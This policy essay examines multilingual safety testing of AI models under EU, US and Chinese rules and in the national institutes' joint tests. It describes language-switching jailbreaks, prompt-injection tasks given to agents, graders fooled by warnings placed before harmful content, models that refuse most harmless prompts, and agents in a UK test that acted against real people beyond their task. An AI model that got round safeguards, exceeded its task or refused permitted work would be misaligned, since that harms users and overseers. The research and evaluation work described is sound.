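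The AI Office may be able to tell which languages a developer tested in from the samples it receives. Under the safety chapter, a developer must send it a report on each model with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. But if a tenth of an evaluation's prompts were in languages other than English, five random samples would all be in English 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The Office can ask for more samples, and should if it wants to know which languages were tested.

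### Could "state of the art" require more languages?

A regulator could cite several passages in the Code to argue that it contains a language requirement. Developers who sign it promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art". The European Commission's glossary defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, the methods that developers themselves accept as best. A company therefore can't justify testing only in English because its competitors do the same. Government institutes have jointly tested models in ten languages, and the developers' own industry association recommends adversarial testing in a broad range of languages.

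The passages on attackers are more specific. They require a developer, when testing a model, to be at least as good at getting dangerous help out of it as the people who might misuse it. Since anyone can use translation software, a tester who writes only in English fails to match even an unskilled attacker. The developer must also test its safeguards against deliberate attacks, taking into account how people have got round them before. Researchers reported as early as 2023 that low-resource languages could be used to get round safeguards.

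The Code also requires "external validity", meaning that test results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Signatories can show this, for example, by documenting how diverse the test conditions were. The requirement seems especially relevant to manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory must assess. A campaign to mislead voters in Slovakia would be in Slovak, and a test of how persuasive the model is in English provides little evidence of how persuasive it is in Slovak.

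Developers can reasonably reply that the Code does not clearly require testing in multiple languages. It has a principle of "contextual" risk assessment, but it explains context as the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available, not language. The drafters also required tests in the relevant "modalities", such as text, images and audio, and could easily have added languages. Risk assessment must also be proportionate, and the diversity of test conditions is only an example of how a company might show external validity. A lawyer could add that it would be unfair to fine a company under a rule that does not make clear how many languages it must test.

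The developers' reply is weakest where attackers are concerned. The Code requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a safeguard that attackers can bypass by switching languages does little to reduce that risk. But this argument supports a duty to search for languages in which safeguards are weak, rather than a fixed list of languages to test. A developer could meet that duty by testing lightly in 100 languages and then more closely in the weakest, or perhaps by showing that its safeguards don't depend on language.

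The Code offers ordinary speakers much less. Signatories must consider risks to public mental health and non-discrimination when they look for systemic risks, but each company then decides whether a given risk is systemic. About 640,000 people in the EU have Maltese as their first mother tongue, and unsafe answers to some of them could be a serious problem in Malta without having a significant impact on the EU market.

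The Code also contains an exemption that could miss gains in capability in languages other than English. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences. If those benchmarks are in English, a model that became much more capable only in Hungarian could pass, unless the company had some other reason to expect more risk.

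### Five models in 24 languages

Whether the EU's official languages need separate tests is partly an empirical question. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested five models in all 24 languages soon after the AI Act came into force. Those models are now outdated, but a regulator could require a similar test.

The test used 100 harmful prompts, chosen at random from an existing English set, and 100 harmless prompts that look harmful, to catch models that refuse too much. Google Translate put all 200 into the other 23 languages. An automated grader, GPT-4o mini, classified each reply as an answer, a refusal or unclear. The companies charged $134.54 for the 24,000 replies, or about half a cent each.

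To measure how well-resourced a language is, Kanepajs and colleagues used its share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. English had 43.8%. Nine of the 24 languages had more than 1%, which counted as high-resource, and twelve had between 0.1% and 1%. The three low-resource languages were Latvian (0.088%), Irish (0.007%) and Maltese (0.004%). They then fitted a curve for each model:

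*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* + *b* log *s*)</sup>)

Here *p* is the probability that the model answers a harmful prompt and *s* is the language's share of the archive in percent. The number *a* sets the general level and *b* shows whether the probability changes with the amount of text. If *b* is negative, the model answers harmful prompts more often in languages with less text. They also fitted straight lines to the rates for each language, with similar results. The percentages in this table come from those lines and assume a language with 1% of the archive, roughly Czech's share.

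| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | More harmful answers in lower-resource languages? | EU languages the product claimed to support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0% | 71% | No clear trend | 3 besides English |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.3% | 89% | No clear trend | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.5% | 55% | No clear trend | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 37% | Yes | 22 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.7% | 39% | Yes | 7 |

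For GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, the trend was too strong to be explained by chance. If the formula uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the fitted rate of harmful answers rises from about 4% in English to 13% in Maltese for GPT-4o, and from about 4% to 18% for Mistral Large 2. Anyone using Maltese would have been three to five times as likely to get a harmful answer as someone using English. None of the models refused significantly more harmless prompts in lower-resource languages.

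The results for the other three models are less reassuring than they look. Claude answered about 1% of 2,400 harmful prompts, or some 24 answers across 24 languages. With so few answers, only a very large difference between Maltese and German, for example, would show up. The two models with the fewest harmful answers also refused the most harmless prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly nine in ten of them, so part of its consistency across languages may have come from refusing almost anything that looked risky. The harmless prompts were chosen to be difficult, and its refusal rate in ordinary use would have been much lower.

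The method has two weak points, which are that native speakers generally did not write or review the prompts, and that nobody compared the automated grader's verdicts with human ones. Kanepajs and colleagues did check one sample of translations. Of 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o answered in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation. One had changed from a question about taking advantage of marginalised groups to one about the advantages such groups have. If translation is worse for languages with fewer resources, errors like this will make models look less safe in small languages than they are. Nobody checked the Maltese translations, but such errors probably don't explain the whole trend, since they would have to account for about 70% of GPT-4o's harmful answers in Maltese, compared with 11% in the Latvian sample.

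The last column of the table matters for any law based on supported languages. Claude's developer claimed to support the fewest languages, and Claude showed no clear trend. ChatGPT's developer claimed 22, but the model behind ChatGPT did worse in smaller languages. Kanepajs and colleagues struggled to find out what companies meant by support, or even which languages they claimed, because the claims often concerned a product such as ChatGPT rather than a particular model. The developers of ChatGPT and Gemini didn't claim support for Irish or Maltese, but both models replied in them.

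### Reporting first, standards later

Based on these results, Kanepajs and colleagues argue for a duty to report, limited at first to models with systemic risk. Developers would report how capable a model is in the EU's 24 official languages, so that people could choose a product that works in theirs. They would also report how easily the model can be jailbroken in all natural languages, since attackers aren't limited to the official ones.

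They don't propose a pass mark, because there was no agreed testing method to base one on. They expect disclosure to lead to standards, as EU rules on reporting emissions led to tighter limits. The list could also grow to include more of the EU's 60 or so national and regional languages. They would have the AI Office enforce the duty and outside auditors check the results, with more access than ordinary users have. They also want public money for datasets in small languages, and citizens' juries to find out which abilities people want from AI and which risks worry them.

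The official-language half of this plan is practical. At their prices, running the 200 prompts costs about $1.12 per language for each model. Developers would also need native speakers and larger samples, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could afford that for 24 languages.

The other half isn't practical as written. Running the same prompts in 7,000 languages would cost less than $8,000 in fees for each model, but no translation service covers most of those languages, and often nobody would be available to check the replies. Kanepajs and colleagues point out that people can also mix languages, which creates millions of possible blends and could make complete testing impossible. A duty to search widely and report the weakest languages found would be easier to meet and serve the same purpose.

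They also concede that companies might treat the reports as a formality. Their experiment suggests that if a law counted only harmful answers, a developer could improve its Maltese score by making the model refuse nearly everything in Maltese, which would prevent harm mainly by making the model useless to Maltese speakers. A reporting duty therefore has to cover needless refusals too, as their test did.

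### California, New York and China

A year later, California addressed part of the problem with a law that requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must state "the languages supported by the frontier model". A system card can serve as this report. The requirement applies to every company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold.

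Companies with revenues above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't link these assessments to the list of languages, so a company could list 40 languages, run every test in English and still comply. It also doesn't define "supported", so a company can lengthen the list to impress customers or shorten it if it is worried about liability. A California State Assembly committee that analysed an earlier draft called the bill "light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for developers' safety plans.

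The list is still useful because anyone can now compare the languages a company says its model supports with the languages in its safety tests, and ask about the difference. But the law focuses on tests for catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Those tests would rarely cover unsafe medical advice in Tagalog or Vietnamese, both widely spoken in California.

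New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also targets severe harm from the largest developers' models. The version the legislature passed in June didn't mention languages, but it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, which would have meant recording the language of the prompts. The governor and legislators then agreed to bring the law closer to California's.

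China specifies the tests in more detail. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public and could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements for it. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. So a government can set a number of questions and a pass mark, which the European and American laws don't do. However, many of the risks on the Chinese list are political, so the test measures obedience to censorship rules as well as safety. Like the European form, the requirements mention languages in connection with training data, and they call for several sources in each language. They don't say what languages the test questions should be in, so a company could meet them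 entirely in Chinese.

### A European law that already counts languages

The EU already requires some technology companies to report by language. Article 42 of its Digital Services Act of 2022 applies to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Twice a year, these platforms must publish how many content moderators they employ for each official language and describe the moderators' linguistic expertise. They must also report how accurate their automated moderation is in each official language.

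A language rule for AI models would need to be very similar to the requirement on automated moderation. A platform's automated moderation and an AI developer's classifiers do much the same job, and both can work well in English and badly in Bulgarian. Large American companies already publish these figures, so a breakdown by language is feasible.

Regulators have also used these published figures. In May 2024 the Commission demanded more information from X after the company's latest report showed that it had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since October 2023 and its coverage from eleven EU languages to seven. The Digital Services Act sets no minimum number of moderators for any language, but the published figures were enough for the Commission to notice the cut and question it.

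This precedent is limited because the number of moderators is a poor measure of how good their decisions are. Error rates are a better measure, but they are hard to compare because each company measures its own. An AI law that required companies to report test results by language would have the same problem unless it also specified the prompts, or at least how to choose and grade them. The regulator would probably have to keep some of the prompts secret, as developers do.

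### Objections to a list in law

A list of languages written into the AI Act could be out of date before it applied, because AI changes faster than legislation. The EU published the final text of the Digital Omnibus eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. That was quick for a European law, but an AI company that releases a new version every ten weeks would have released three in that time. Legislators can avoid an outdated list by putting only the method for choosing languages in the law, for example "all official languages, plus any others that the AI Office adds each year", and leaving the details to the Code of Practice, which is easier to revise.

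Deciding whose languages count is harder. The EU's 24 official languages are the obvious choice there because governments have already agreed on them. But the list includes Irish, the first mother tongue of about 190,000 people in the EU, and omits Catalan, which has millions of speakers. It also omits Luxembourgish, the national language of a member state, and Turkish and Arabic, which many people in Germany and France speak at home. Some migrants have more reason than most to ask a chatbot about a medical or legal problem in their own language, because they can't easily ask a local doctor or lawyer. A rule based on how many residents speak a language would serve them better than one based on official status, though it would need good census data and would leave out Irish.

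An official list might even make things worse for the languages left off it. Companies have limited testing budgets, and a legal duty to test in Slovenian could draw money and staff away from Hausa or Bengali, which have far more speakers but no European regulator to require testing. Supporters of EU regulation often hope instead for a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply European rules everywhere because making one product for the whole world is simpler. Kanepajs and colleagues expect this to happen with language reporting. It seems likely for safeguards that work in any language, but improving a model's Slovenian results with extra Slovenian training data does little to make it safer in Hausa.

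Developers may also withhold products from small markets to avoid the cost of testing. If testing in Maltese takes a month and Malta brings in little revenue, a company might release its model there late or not at all. Maltese speakers would then avoid the model's risks but also miss its benefits. In 2024 Kanepajs and colleagues found no documented case of a company cutting off a model's abilities in a particular language, although some had restricted features such as image generation and singing. The danger depends heavily on what the law requires. A duty to publish results, including bad ones, gives a company little reason to withhold a model, but it has much more reason if the model must reach a pass mark in every official language before release. That requirement could also delay the model for all 450 million people in the EU because of a problem in one language.

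A legal duty also requires a regulator who can check a model's answers. The AI Office can demand a developer's Maltese results and run its own test, but people in Malta are best able to judge whether a reply about suicide is safe in Maltese and whether the helpline it recommends exists.

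## The case for national institutes testing their own languages

Several governments already employ people at national AI safety or security institutes to judge whether a model's answers are safe in their own languages. These institutes test advanced models and study how to test them well. They could divide the world's languages among themselves, with Kenya's institute testing new models in Swahili and Japan's in Japanese, and give developers the results before release. The Frontier Model Forum calls the institutes "natural partners for native-language evaluation development", and an international network of them has tried this division of labour on a small scale.

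### Access without a veto

Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has had three names since 2024 and is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's document of the same name describes CAISSI as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

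Both institutes get access to unreleased models by agreement with developers. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the American centre evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with it since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government had renegotiated both.

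Neither institute can block a release. In May, Axios wrote that the White House was reportedly considering making companies clear new models before release. But the administration's framework for testing hacking abilities, finalised in August, is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The EU's AI Office, as a regulator, has stronger powers. If Kenya's institute found that a new model gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili, it could warn the developer and perhaps the public, but the developer could still release the model.

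The American agreements also concern national security, which mostly means weapons and cyberattacks. They are better suited to addressing the risk that someone will seek dangerous help in a language where safeguards are weak than the risk to ordinary speakers of that language.

### The network and its pilot

The institutes' network dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run three rounds of joint tests.

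| Round | Models | Languages | Subject of the language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | General knowledge |
| First results February 2025, full report June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | Replies to harmful requests |
| First results July 2025, full report January 2026 | Two unnamed models | 9 | Agents faced with fraud and leaks of private data |

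In the first round, a pilot described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American institute gave Llama 3.1 a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the testers had given the model worked examples of how to reason through a question, all in English. After discussing the results, the members concluded that native speakers could write such examples in each language, which might make the comparison fairer.

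The most useful result for planning how to divide up languages came from a test in English. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same model the same school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. After comparing their code, the institutes traced the gap to how their software picked the answer out of each reply and how long they let the replies run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If Kenya had tested Swahili and Japan had tested Japanese with different settings, they could easily have mistaken a gap of this size for a difference between the languages.

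### Ten languages and two models

In the second round, the institutes avoided this problem by having Singapore run the main tests in every language. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). All the network's members except the United States took part. The full report, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), first came out in June 2025.

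The complete test had 699 prompts per language: 251 jailbreak attempts, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Some prompts were harmless, to test how the models handled ordinary questions. The 6,000 or more translated prompts came from three existing sets, two in English and one in Japanese. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. Each institute that graded answers covered one to three languages.

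The two models averaged 85.1% and 73.7% acceptable answers, with fairly little difference between languages. Both usually did slightly worse outside English, even in Mandarin and Japanese, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Many people would have expected worse results for Telugu or Swahili. However, these results are averages over very different kinds of prompt.

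Average scores across all tasks differed by only about one percentage point between French and English, but the differences on some tasks were larger and went in both directions. Both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions, and 8 to 10 points better in English on jailbreaks. On privacy prompts more widely, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8% below the best of them for one model and about 14% below for the other. English replies often opened with a warning and then gave the private information anyway.

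Jailbreaks were the weakest category overall, and the results differed by language. In Japan's own analysis, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Korea's institute looked at 127 jailbreak attempts that had worked in either Korean or English but not both, and 98 of them had worked in Korean. Japanese and Korean are well-resourced languages, so a developer who assumed that only languages with little data need extra testing would have missed these weaknesses.

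### Where people and the automated grader disagreed

The institutes also tested whether a language model could do the grading. Its verdicts differed from the human graders' in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, the rate was 5% or less.

Detailed results from Japan's institute show that the automated grader erred only by passing answers that human graders had found unacceptable. On 400 prompts put to each of the two models, the human graders found 111 unacceptable answers, and the automated grader passed 59 of them, more than half. It would have reported an unacceptable rate of 10% instead of 20% for one model, and under 3% instead of 7.5% for the other. Most often, it passed replies that began with a warning and missed the harmful details that followed.

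The low rates of disagreement elsewhere are less reassuring than they look. The Japanese team said its graders could see the automated verdict while they worked, and recommended hiding it in future. If graders in other languages also saw it, some may have deferred to it, which would have inflated the agreement rate.

Four Korean reviewers also often disagreed with each other, and sometimes one changed their own verdict on a second reading. Farsi had only one grader. Korea's AI Safety Institute lists subjective grading, imperfect translation and the limits of automated evaluation among the round's findings.

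### What the ten-language results can support

Vij and colleagues acknowledge that the reported results come from a single run in each language, that few people checked the grading, and that translated prompts often kept foreign names and situations. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are almost useless for judging the models people use now. The findings about method remain more relevant, because testing a newer model still requires well-translated prompts and someone who can grade the answers.

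The ten languages also didn't all get the same test. The Canadian team translated about 150 of the 699 prompts into Cantonese and about 250 into Farsi. Neither set included the jailbreaks, which were the hardest category in the other languages. The models sometimes answered in a different language from the prompt. One answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. Its Cantonese score therefore mostly measures the safety of its English and Mandarin answers, although those are the answers a Cantonese speaker would have received.

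This test also came after release. Anyone could already download both models, as they could Llama 3.1 in the pilot. The institutes showed that they can work together on testing languages, but not that they can do it in the weeks between a developer finishing a model and launching it. Korea AISI says the third round ran from April to July, while Anthropic's last two releases came ten weeks apart.

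### How the languages got on the list

The institutes wanted a mix of languages with more and fewer resources, but they also needed staff who spoke them. Canada tested Cantonese and Farsi because it had people who spoke them. None of the languages tested by the institutes was indigenous to Canada. Most Telugu speakers live in India, which isn't a member of the group. Spanish, which has around half a billion speakers, wasn't tested. The European Union took part, but the tests covered only two of its 24 official languages, English and French.

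This was a reasonable way to choose languages for an experiment on methods, but it would be a poor way to set a safety requirement because it favours languages whose speakers happen to work for a member government.

The third round dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each language. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as an email program. In some tasks the user asked for help with a fraud. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal data or money.

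One model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The other averaged 23%. English scored slightly higher overall, but only because of the first model. The low scores partly reflect incompetence, because in some tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools. In English, this happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks. With only 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

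Automated grading got worse when the graders had to follow an agent's actions. Depending on the language, one automated grader disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute with native speakers is therefore most useful for testing agents, which developers are now selling most heavily, and for testing in languages whose native speakers are hardest for a company to find.

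### What the institutes do between rounds

Outside the joint rounds, few of the institutes do much work on languages.

| Body | Work on languages |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Helped lead the ten-language round; coordinates the network in 2026; its featured research is on hacking and persuasion |
| United States | Ran the fourteen-language knowledge test in 2024; took no part in the two later rounds |
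| Singapore | Ran the tests in both later rounds; published the ten-language prompts through Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit |
| Japan | Translated a Japanese safety dataset into ten languages; graded the Japanese answers |
| South Korea | Graded the Korean answers; tested how settings and model size affect agents |
| Kenya | Graded the Kiswahili answers; wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent round |
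| European Union | Took part in the ten-language round; ran hacking tests in the third |
| India | Announced an institute in January 2025 but isn't in the network; obtained the companies' pledges in New Delhi |

The American institute, CAISI, matters most because it can test unreleased models from five leading developers, but it has not taken part in the network's language tests since the pilot. Kenya's institute has Swahili speakers, but in the joint tests it graded answers that Singapore's institute had collected. The institutes could use the same arrangement before a release. CAISI or the British institute would run every member's prompts on the unreleased model and send the answers to the Kenyan or Japanese institute for grading. Developers would have to agree to let their models' answers leave the country, which should be easy for questions about self-harm but much harder for questions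 about nerve agents.

The network's priorities have shifted. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its mandate changed too. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members still agree that tests should consider different languages and cultures.

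But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, doesn't explain how to choose languages. It excludes tests of safeguards, such as the ten-language round, and assumes that testers will use existing tests, which most languages don't have. The network's members will next pay particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

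### The New Delhi commitments

India has hundreds of languages but is not a member of the network, and it asked companies for a promise instead. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit. The summit series began in 2023 with a focus on existential risk and had since shifted to AI's effects in the real world (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At the summit, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary.

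The commitments contain two pledges. The first concerns research on how people use AI. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* says the aim is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking on the impact of AI on jobs", skills and the economy. The second concerns languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, the commitments recognise a need for models that work better in many languages, and for tests that cover "under-represented languages and cultural contexts". *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" that developers test their models in multiple languages, which is a much stronger promise than recognising a need for tests.

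The companies that signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, which lists no Chinese company. Signatories can choose their own tools and methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

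The Frontier Model Forum, which includes all five American signatories, has since published a July brief that cites the commitments and gives advice but no results. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 does give results, but Hindi is the only Indian language it names in its harmful-request tests, and the card gives no separate score for Hindi. Anthropic could still fairly say that it has tested in several languages.

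The pledge would be more useful if national institutes supplied the tests. India's institute could write prompts in Telugu and Bengali, ask the companies that signed to run them before each release, and publish the scores by language. A company that refused would have to explain how it was keeping the pledge.

### Why an institute might do this better than a company

The joint exercise shows what a native speaker can catch. When a user asked in English how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed guns, the model advised avoiding contact and telling the authorities. In Farsi it advised talking to the neighbour. Asked about denying girls an education, it condemned the idea in English but disagreed only mildly in Farsi. That Farsi answer passed under the official criteria, and it took a Farsi speaker to notice that it could reinforce the belief. A company can hire native speakers too,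 but it has to find and vet them for each language. An institute can build a permanent staff and have them test every company's models, which also makes the results comparable.

An institute also has a better claim to decide what counts as safe. Whether an answer about copyright, medicine or a criminal trial is acceptable depends partly on local law, and Korea's reviewers found a case where only one of the two models gave an answer that fitted Korean law. Customs matter too. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid saying no directly, and a grader from elsewhere might miss a polite refusal, as the automated grader often did in Farsi. A public body in Nairobi that answers to Kenya's elected government has more right to settle such questions for Kenyans than a company in San Francisco does.

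Security is the argument for having national institutes test the most dangerous subjects in their own languages. The Frontier Model Forum thinks publicly funded institutes are well placed to bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities for sensitive tests. For example, a Korean chemist with a government clearance can write questions about chemical weapons in Korean, so a company doesn't have to send her its own questions.

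Government facilities can fail too. In August, Britain's institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October. If one of the most experienced institutes had this trouble, a new one with a handful of staff shouldn't start by testing for cyberattacks. It could start with self-harm, medical advice and fraud, where tests depend far more on native speakers than on secure laboratories.

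### Languages without an institute

Most countries have no institute, and most of those that do can't cover many languages. The network has ten members, which represent 35 countries if every EU member state is counted. Of the ten most populous countries, only the United States belongs, and the network has one member in Africa and none in Latin America or South Asia. If each member took on three languages, the most any of them graded in the ten-language round, they would cover at most 30. If all 193 members of the United Nations took on three each, the total would be at most 579, and in practice far lower, because dozens would choose English, French, Spanish or Arabic.

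Supporters can reply that 30 languages would still be more than four times the number Anthropic names for its harmful-request tests. Countries could also share an institute. Kenya's work on Swahili is useful in Tanzania and Uganda, and a regional body for West Africa could test Hausa and Yoruba with staff from several universities. Singapore published its tools and prompts, so a new institute could start with those.

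An institute testing a language that crosses borders also has to choose which version to test. Canada's institute tested formal Farsi as written in Iran, and recommended that later rounds include speakers of Dari and Tajik, its close relatives in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. It also noted that people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Other languages lack an obvious institute to test them. Kurdish has perhaps 30 million speakers, mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, but none of those countries is in the network. No government has Romani as its main language, so no institute would start with it.

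The best answer for languages with no national institute to test them is for other countries to do it, as Canada did with Farsi. Germany or Sweden could test Kurdish with help from their many Kurdish residents. This would work for languages with a large diaspora in a rich country. It would do little for Fulani herders in the Sahel, because few of their language's tens of millions of speakers live in countries like Germany or Canada.

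### Governments hostile to their own minorities

Some governments shouldn't test all of their country's languages. China's security test for chatbots already treats many political subjects as risks. A Chinese institute that tested models in Uyghur would probably mark a frank answer about the detention of Uyghurs as unsafe, and a developer that followed its advice would make the model worse for the people the test was meant to protect. Myanmar's government denies most Rohingya citizenship and has no reason to care whether a chatbot gives them good medical advice. Successful safety work also carries a risk, because a classifier that works well enough in Tibetan to block requests for help with a bomb can also help a censor.

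An institute abroad can sometimes test a language better than one in the country where it is mainly spoken. Iran's government would judge answers about women's rights poorly, whereas Canada's Farsi grader criticised the model for being too mild about girls' education. Developers could also reject any institute's standard for political subjects and use its native speakers only for harms that nearly everyone agrees on, such as suicide and poisoning. But a tester abroad may be protecting a slightly different group, as Canada was when it graded Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in mind.

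Democratic governments can also put pressure on their institutes. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. If a government can influence what its institute tests, it can also influence which languages it leaves out, and immigrants' languages would be easy to cut. Letting any institute test any language would reduce the damage, since Canada could test languages the United States dropped. But some institute would still have to choose to spend money on Rohingya, and none of the network's members has much reason of its own to do so.

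## The case that every group of speakers is owed the same protection

A moral principle could supply the missing reason to test models in languages such as Rohingya. If developers owe every group of speakers the same protection, they can't skip a language because the people who speak it are poor, few or stateless. Civil-society groups, researchers and at least one AI company have defended versions of this principle. Their argument has four steps:

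1. A developer that offers a model to people exposes them to its risks.
2. Those risks are larger in languages where developers have done less safety work.
3. The speakers of these languages didn't choose this, and they gain less from the model.
4. The developer therefore owes them protection comparable to what English speakers get, or a good reason for giving them less.

### From exposure to duty

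Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, that people relied heavily on Mistral's models in many languages, although Mistral claimed to support only a handful. A company that knows people use its model in unsupported languages and takes their money has in effect accepted them as customers, so it can't easily object that it puts only invited users at risk. That objection works better for a developer whose open model someone else adapts to a new language.

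Evidence is mixed on whether risks are larger in languages that get less safety work. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training rarely happens in languages other than English, and Peppin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in languages with fewer resources. In the institutes' ten-language test, however, average scores differed fairly little, and English did worse than other languages on privacy. A model may turn out to be safe in a language nobody has tested, but until someone tests it, speakers of that language bear a risk of unknown size while the developer saves the cost of testing.

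Speakers clearly didn't choose how well AI serves their language. When Cohere's research lab recruited volunteers to build training data for its Aya project, the Burmese team began with 35 motivated people, then stopped contributing when civil war broke out. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), which compares 6,003 languages, reports that economic conditions and infrastructure help predict how AI develops in a language, even after allowing for the AI resources the language already has. A developer that offers its product to these speakers has a duty to make it safe for them, even though it didn't cause the war or the poverty.

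It is harder to tell whether speakers of these languages gain less from AI. Song, Cho and colleagues (2026), of South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the UN Development Programme, describe a "double tax" of higher costs and worse answers in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*. Models process text in fragments called tokens and often need more of them for the same sentence in a less common language, which can make using AI up to five times as expensive. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 81 on a set of tasks in English and averaged 67 in 14 African languages, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. Newer models do better. Claude Fable 5.1's 94% average on a knowledge test in 42 languages suggests that the gap has narrowed, at least for the more widely spoken African languages.

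Someone with no doctor nearby may also gain more from a mediocre chatbot than a Californian gains from an excellent one. This weakens the claim about benefits but strengthens the case for protection, because that person also has nobody to correct a dangerous answer.

### What supporters ask for

Bhatia and colleagues work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and two university centres in Delhi and Washington. They call it "essential" that AI systems "work equally well across languages". They want speakers and local experts to help design and run the tests, independent researchers to be able to test models without legal threats, and companies to publish detailed results regularly. Yet they accept that companies can choose which problems to fix. These demands are modest for people who consider equal performance essential, and they rely mainly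 on publicity to get companies to fix the problems.

Supporters of equal protection want speakers involved in testing because outsiders don't know what to ask. Tuberculosis is common in India, for example, so a health test translated from English might leave out questions about it that many Indian users have. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built an Indian test suite, Samiksha, with help from community health workers, who knew which terms people use and how long an answer they want.

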